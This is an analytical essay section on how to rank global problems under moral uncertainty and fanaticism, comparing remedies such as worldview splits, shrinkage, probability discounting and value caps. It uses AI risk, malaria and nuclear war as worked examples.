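Timid theories have trouble with much less exotic choices. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a raffle with a 10% chance of activating a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An improved machine saves 10,000, but it fails once in every hundred activations and then saves only 999 lives. The next version saves 100,000 lives, or 998 when it fails. Each version usually saves ten times as many people as the last and at worst saves one fewer. After 1,000 such improvements, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people, or nobody when it fails. The chance of saving anyone has fallen only from 10% to 9.9%, yet a timid theory can imply that the last machine is no better than the first.

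It seems reasonable that the better of two gambles should stay better if we double every payoff in both. Wilkinson also argues that someone who rejects fanaticism must either give up this principle or accept sudden jumps, where no payoff at one probability, however large, is better than a trivial payoff at a very slightly higher one. In practice, we rarely know probabilities precisely enough to tell which side of such a jump we are on.

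Timid theories can also make a choice depend on events it does not affect. Suppose the value of the whole world has an upper limit. The closer the world already is to that limit, the less another saved life adds, so a donor comparing two charities might need to know how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson calls this the Egyptology Objection, after a similar argument in population ethics.

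A theory can avoid that result by ignoring any fixed amount of value common to both options, but it then faces a problem when the common amount is uncertain. Wilkinson takes a safe option that gives v and a risky one that gives V with probability ε, and supposes that a theory rates the risky one no better. He then adds to both options the unknown value B of everything that happened in the ancient Indus Valley. If B is uncertain enough, adding v barely raises the chance of reaching any given total, and adding the small chance of V raises it at least as much, so almost any theory must prefer the risky option. A donor following the theory must therefore choose the risky option while knowing that the theory would no longer prefer it if archaeologists discovered B, whatever its value.

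This may matter outside philosophy. Wilkinson cites an argument by Tarsney that our actual uncertainty about the value of distant planets is broad enough to have this effect for chances as low as one in a billion, and probably lower. If Tarsney is right, even someone who rejects fanaticism will have to accept many long shots.

### What the reckless have to accept

Recklessness conflicts with a different principle, that a gamble cannot be better than every one of its possible results. Beckstead and Thomas show this with a series of growing payoffs. Under a reckless theory, they can choose the payoffs so that a 1 in 2 chance of the first is better than some starting amount for certain, a 1 in 4 chance of the second is better than the first for certain, a 1 in 8 chance of the third is better than the second for certain, and so on without end. They then combine all these chances in a single gamble.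 Under such a theory, the gamble is better than every prize it could give, so someone who had just won any of them would rather give it up and play again.

Reckless people are also likely to become obsessed with infinite payoffs. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite reward is better than any sure thing, the same chance of an infinite reward must be at least as good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who can spend their resources either on a finite utopia or on research into achieving infinite value. In this scenario infinite value is impossible, and the descendants are nearly certain of that. If they were obsessed with it, they would probably still spend almost everything on the research, and would continue as long as any doubt remained.

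Wilkinson concludes that accepting fanaticism is less bad than rejecting it, while Beckstead and Thomas leave the paradox unresolved. Neither position settles where AI risk belongs in a ranking, because the usual estimates for AI safety do not involve such tiny probabilities. The estimates discussed earlier imply that $1 billion would reduce extinction risk by between 1 in 1,850 and 1 in 100,000. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, an American has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in a car accident in a given year, and nobody thinks wearing a seat belt is fanatical. The charge of fanaticism is fairer against someone who would keep AI risk at the top of the ranking no matter how little the work reduced the risk.

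### Publishing a ranking for each set of values

The least intrusive remedy is to leave the influence of scale alone and show how much of it comes from values. The ranker keeps the same factual estimates, scores each problem under several moral views, and publishes the results side by side. The table compares three problems this way, using AI risk's expected funding for 2026 and assuming that nuclear war is as solvable as AI risk.

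| Problem | Only people now alive | 80,000 Hours' exchange rate | 100 trillion future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk | 20.5 | 23.5 | 29.3 |
| Global health | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Nuclear war | 18 | 18 | 23.8 |

AI risk comes first in every column, but its lead over global health grows from half a point to more than nine. In the first column the two are practically tied, and global health would lead if the catastrophe could come at any time in the century. Nuclear war overtakes global health only in the last column. AI risk's lead over nuclear war depends less on values. It is 5.5 points in the last two columns but only 2.5 in the first, where the deaths in a nuclear war that humanity survives keep nuclear war's score at 18.

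The number of tables can become unmanageable. Three views about future people, three weights for animals and two attitudes to risk already make 18 rankings. Publishing them also doesn't settle factual disagreements. For example, if the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.1% instead of 10%, AI risk scores four points lower in every column.

A bigger drawback is that separate rankings leave an undecided donor without an overall ranking to act on. The donor could average the columns, weighted by how likely they think each view is to be correct, but the column with the largest stakes can then determine the result. In the first column, nuclear war is a tenth as promising as global health, and in the last it is about 79 times as promising. If saving a life today is worth the same on both views, nuclear war ranks above global health on average once the donor gives the last column more than about a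 1.1% chance of being correct.

Beckstead and Thomas prove a more general result. Suppose that each moral theory a person finds possible ranks gambles by expected utility, that the person does too, and that the person prefers any option that one theory favours and none opposes. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the person's utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' functions:

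u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

Because all the weights are positive, the sum has no upper limit if even one theory puts no upper limit on value. The person must then be reckless, even if they consider that theory very unlikely. Beckstead and Thomas point out that this could equally be a reason to treat moral uncertainty differently. Gustafsson and Torpman, for example, defend following whichever theory one thinks most probable. That prevents a theory one considers 1% likely from determining the decision, but it also ignores a theory one considers 49% likely.

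### Splitting the budget between worldviews

A large funder can act on several columns at once. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky explained why Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, intended to. Many of its comparisons depended on questions that reasonable people answer very differently. For instance, some think chickens have essentially no moral significance compared with humans, while others think they are at least 1–10% as important.

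Open Philanthropy's case for diversifying its giving relied largely on strong uncertainty about which worldview was most reasonable. Investors diversify to avoid ruin, but as *Worldview diversification* observes, a philanthropist who fails to do any good suffers nothing comparable to bankruptcy. Open Philanthropy aimed to be neutral about risk in that sense.

Karnofsky (2018), in *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, proposed dividing capital into "buckets", one for each worldview. The worldviews differ on questions such as which beings matter morally, how much animals count, and how to weigh present against future wellbeing. The size of each bucket would depend partly on how plausible the funder found the worldview, how much value was at stake according to it, and "fairness agreements" between worldviews.

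The split depends heavily on how much weight the stakes get. Suppose that returns within each worldview are logarithmic, so that spending x on a worldview with weight w does w × ln x of good. The next dollar then does w ÷ x of good. The best split makes this equal across worldviews, so each worldview's share of the budget equals its share of the total weight. If a funder with $1 billion weights two worldviews by plausibility alone, at 60% and 40%, the less plausible one gets $400 million. But if the funder also multiplies by the stakes and the weights become a million to one, the worldview with the smaller weight gets about $1,000. When stakes differ this much, diminishing returns alone cannot justify a substantial split, and the funder also has to limit the influence of the stakes.

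That decision is a large loss under the worldview with the highest stakes. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious guess about AI safety, a funder who moves $100 million from AI to malaria prevention saves 20,000 lives but gives up 100 million expected lives, if the future would contain 100 trillion lives. Someone who counts only present people would approve of the move, because on the same guess it saves 12,000 more present lives than it gives up. Longtermists have far more to lose from the split than the other side has to gain, so anyone proposing it as a bargain would have to explain why longtermists should accept it.

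Coefficient Giving still works this way. It says that four broad worldviews currently guide its grants, including one about global health and wellbeing and another about global catastrophic risks. They differ in their moral priorities, the evidence they rely on and their expected timelines for results. The funder says it divides its efforts because it is uncertain which worldviews are most promising and because it can support several of them meaningfully. The second reason applies much less to someone giving $1,000 a year.

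Recent grants show this split. According to GiveWell, the funder committed $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, partly because of a new estimate that they are about as cost-effective as the funder's other global health opportunities. That comparison is within one worldview, so the larger scale of AI risk doesn't affect it. The funder expected the $175 million to be a little over 10% of its giving that year, which implies a planned total of somewhat less than $1.75 billion. Manifund's figure of $1 billion for catastrophic risks would be more than half of that, though the forecasts were made at different times and the total may have grown since.

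In 2026 Coefficient Giving announced its largest grant ever, $276 million for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, funded jointly with GiveWell. The same update invited founders to start organisations to tackle unsolved problems in AI safety. By September, Coefficient Giving described itself as "urgently scaling" its work on AI and biosecurity, and was also expanding its giving to global health and wellbeing. A funder that simply maximised expected value on longtermist assumptions would have little reason to fund the nets.

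### Counting only what money and staff can reach

Charity Entrepreneurship, an organisation that helps people start charities, objects to total scale because most charities run out of some resource long before they have helped everyone affected by a problem. If a charity that performs operations will run short of surgeons, equipment or money before it can help 20 million people, it makes no difference whether 20 million or 200 million need operations. A vaccination charity can often grow much further, even if the disease it prevents affects fewer people.

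The proposed remedy is to estimate how far work on a problem could grow before it reaches each limit, such as funding, talent, logistics or the size of the problem, and to use the lowest estimate. For funding, Charity Entrepreneurship suggests estimating what the field could reasonably raise over the next two to five years. The organisation thinks the method matters especially for wild animals. Trillions of them may need help, but there is so little money and so few people are willing to work on the problem that a charity would stop growing long before it mattered whether there were a billion animals or a billion billion.

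People usually reply that tractability already accounts for this, which is arithmetically correct. Suppose doubling a surgery budget would pay for 100,000 more operations. If 20 million people need one, the doubling solves 0.5% of the problem, and if 200 million do, it solves 0.05%. The larger problem gains two points for scale and loses two for tractability, so both problems get the same total score.

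Charity Entrepreneurship has two answers. The first is that people often argue for a cause because of its size without mentioning tractability. The second is that when they do consider tractability, they tend to think of how quickly work can start. For example, three surgeons who found a charity may make rapid progress at first, which makes the problem look highly tractable even though the charity will soon be unable to hire a fourth surgeon. These are good criticisms of careless scoring, but they don't show that the formula itself is wrong.

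A thesis chapter, *How should we prioritise among the world's problems?*, suggests a way to avoid the mistake. Returns usually diminish, so one solvability score cannot describe a whole problem, and the scorer needs to know how much each further amount of money would achieve. The chapter also argues that, once we have ruled out the hopeless problems, ranking the rest means comparing the best solutions we know for each. A scorer who has a particular solution in mind is unlikely to overlook a shortage of surgeons.

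The limiting-factor method does little to reduce scale's influence on AI risk. A shortage of staff can limit how many patients a charity treats, but AI safety work changes the probability of a single event that affects everyone. A shortage there limits how far the risk falls, but not how many people benefit. Suppose the field can add only 300 suitable people to the 1,100 it had in 2025. That is about a third of a doubling, so if each doubling removes 1% of the risk, a 10% risk would fall by 0.035 percentage points. This would save 2.8 million lives in expectation if only present people count and 35 billion if there will be 100 trillion future lives.

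The method also tends to favour causes that are ready to grow now. The world spent $3 million on AI safety in 2015. An estimate at that time of how much the field could absorb within five years might have discouraged some of the investment that later helped it grow. Funders can often remove a limit by training people or founding organisations, although Charity Entrepreneurship warns that this is not easy.

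### Shrinking uncertain estimates

Extreme estimates are often wrong, so another remedy is to move each estimate towards a prior, a starting view of how good causes usually are. The less reliable the estimate, the further it moves. Karnofsky has argued for adjusting cost-effectiveness estimates in this way.

The calculation is simplest in orders of magnitude. Let a typical cause have a value of 0, so that a cause with a value of 3 is a thousand times as good. Suppose that the true values of causes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. Someone estimates that a new cause has a value of 10, which makes it ten billion times as good as a typical one, but estimates of this kind have an error with a standard deviation of 4. The adjusted estimate is

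10 × 2² ÷ (2² + 4²) = 2

The cause is now only 100 times as good as a typical one, and an advantage in tractability or neglectedness could easily outweigh that.

However, 2 is the median. The true value could be higher or lower, and the variance that remains is 2² × 4² ÷ (2² + 4²) = 3.2. Because this uncertainty is in orders of magnitude, the possible gains above the median are vastly larger than the possible losses below it. The formula for the mean of such a lognormal distribution gives

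2 + 3.2 × (ln 10) ÷ 2 ≈ 5.7

On average, then, the cause is about 480,000 times as good as the typical one. Half of that average comes from the roughly 1 in 50,000 chance that its true value is above 9.4. Scale can therefore dominate again because of outcomes that will almost certainly never happen, and a donor who maximises expected value has no reason to leave them out.

The result also depends on what the donor compares the cause with. If the alternative is a typical health programme whose value we know to be 0, the new cause is 480,000 times as good in expectation. If the alternative is another cause we know nothing about, its value also has a long tail, with a median of 0 but a mean of about 4.6, so the new cause is only 12 times as good. A ranking by means can therefore favour causes simply because nobody has studied them.

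A ranker who uses medians avoids this and can shrink each factor according to its reliability. With the 2026 funding figures, AI risk leads nuclear war by 5.5 points, because it gains 6 for scale and loses half a point for neglectedness. If errors in scale estimates are as large as the real differences in scale, shrinking halves the scale gap to 3 points. The total lead then falls to 2.5, a close call by 80,000 Hours' standard. Estimates of annual spending have much smaller errors, so the neglectedness scores hardly need to change.

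The main weakness of the method is that the prior is a judgement. With a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, a cause ten orders of magnitude better than the typical one should turn up about once in 3.5 million. If that is too pessimistic, the method will hide the exceptional causes that a ranking is supposed to find. A wider prior would shrink the estimate less and leave a longer tail.

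### Ignoring small probabilities

One way to remove that tail is to ignore very unlikely outcomes. The simplest rule treats any outcome with a probability below some threshold as impossible. Beckstead and Thomas think this rule is hopeless as it stands, because which outcomes it ignores depends on how finely we describe them. "Ten years of happy life" might have a probability of one half, but it covers countless slightly different lives, each of which may have a probability below the threshold.

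They offer a better version, which they call tail discounting. It ignores the best and worst ends of the distribution, except to break ties, and takes an ordinary average of the rest. This gives sensible results for most everyday gambles, but it still treats probabilities close to the threshold very strangely. Creating 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability just below the threshold can be no better than creating one good life with a probability just above it. Any threshold low enough to seem harmless also permits some bets that look reckless. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a reward is better than any given sure thing if the reward is large enough.

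The same AI safety work can pass or fail such a rule, depending on whether we apply it to all the spending or to a single donation. Suppose that a donor ignores any chance of making a difference below 1 in 100,000. If $1 billion has a 1 in 1,850 chance of making a difference, it passes. At the same rate, a $5,000 donation has a chance of about 1 in 370 million, so it counts for nothing. Since 200,000 such donations add up to $1 billion, the rule makes the value of the work depend on how many people pay for it.

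If we apply the threshold to the outcomes themselves, AI safety passes whatever the size of the donation. A 10% extinction risk and the chance of survival are both far above the threshold, so the rule counts even a tiny shift in probability between them. The rule would ignore a catastrophe with a one-in-a-million chance. AI risk can still rank highly under this version, though it excludes the least likely futures with the largest populations. In her paper on the far future, Petra Kosonen accepts that discounting small probabilities protects us from swindlers who promise astronomical rewards, but, according to a forum *Summary*, she argues against treating it as an easy answer to longtermism.

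### Putting a limit on total value

Someone ranking causes can instead keep every probability and cap the value of any outcome. If no cause in the shrinkage example could be more than a million times as good as the typical one, the mean would fall from 480,000 to about 27,000. The cap matters most when the largest estimates come from enormous future populations.

A limit can have perverse effects, however, if it applies to the value of the whole world. Suppose that n lives have a value of n ÷ (1 + n ÷ 10¹²). A small population then counts almost fully, but no population can be worth more than a trillion lives. A future of 100 trillion people is worth about 0.99 trillion, so extinction is roughly a hundredth as bad as it was without the limit. But the limit also reduces the value of preventing malaria. If humanity survives and 100 trillion people live, the world's value is so close to the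 maximum that saving one more life adds only about a ten-thousandth of what it would without the limit. Saving someone now would add nearly its full value only if humanity dies out.

| Chance of extinction | Break-even cut without the limit | Break-even cut with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 50 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 4.5 billion |

The last two columns give the cut in extinction risk that $1 billion must achieve to match 200,000 lives saved from malaria. The limit makes AI safety ten times harder to justify if the risk is 10%, but nine times easier if it is 0.1%. At 0.1%, humanity will probably have a long future, so saving people from malaria adds almost nothing to the total. Most people who propose a limit surely want the opposite of this second result.

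Beckstead and Thomas describe a similar case. The inhabitants of a utopia are almost sure that their ancestors also lived well. On some theories with an upper limit, they should give up a modest benefit for everyone to benefit a few people in the unlikely event that the past was terrible. This is because if the past was good, as is more likely, the world is already so good that benefiting everyone barely improves it.

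A donor could apply the limit only to the good their own action does. The break-even cut is then about 1 in 5 million whatever the chance of extinction, and events elsewhere no longer affect the choice. This makes the limit easier to use in a ranking, but Beckstead and Thomas note that philosophers have raised objections to evaluating only the difference one makes. Someone also has to choose the limit, and the only apparent reason to prefer a trillion lives to a hundred trillion is that it gives a more comfortable result.

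### Capping the scores

The crudest remedy is to cap the scale score, as 80,000 Hours' one-to-five ratings of 2014 did in effect. A cap is easy to apply and prevents a single huge number from determining the ranking. The table shows the effect of capping scale at 12 points in the 80,000 Hours rubric, using the most recent funding figures and the same solvability assumptions as before.

| Problem | Total, uncapped | Total with scale capped at 12 |
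|---|---|---|
| AI risk | 23.5 | 19.5 |
| Global health | 20 | 19 |
| Factory farming | 19.8 | 19.8 |
| Nuclear war | 18 | 18 |

The cap moves factory farming into first place, but all four problems are now within two points of each other, so the order means very little. The cap narrows the gaps by discarding information. Twelve points correspond to a cut of 0.1% in extinction risk, so AI risk would get the same score whether the chance of catastrophe was 0.1%, 10% or 100%. People who care only about those alive today need that forecast as much as anyone, so the cap discards evidence that matters even to critics of longtermism, who may welcome a lower score for AI. Shrinking an uncertain estimate would also narrow the gap, but the score could still rise if better evidence of danger appeared.
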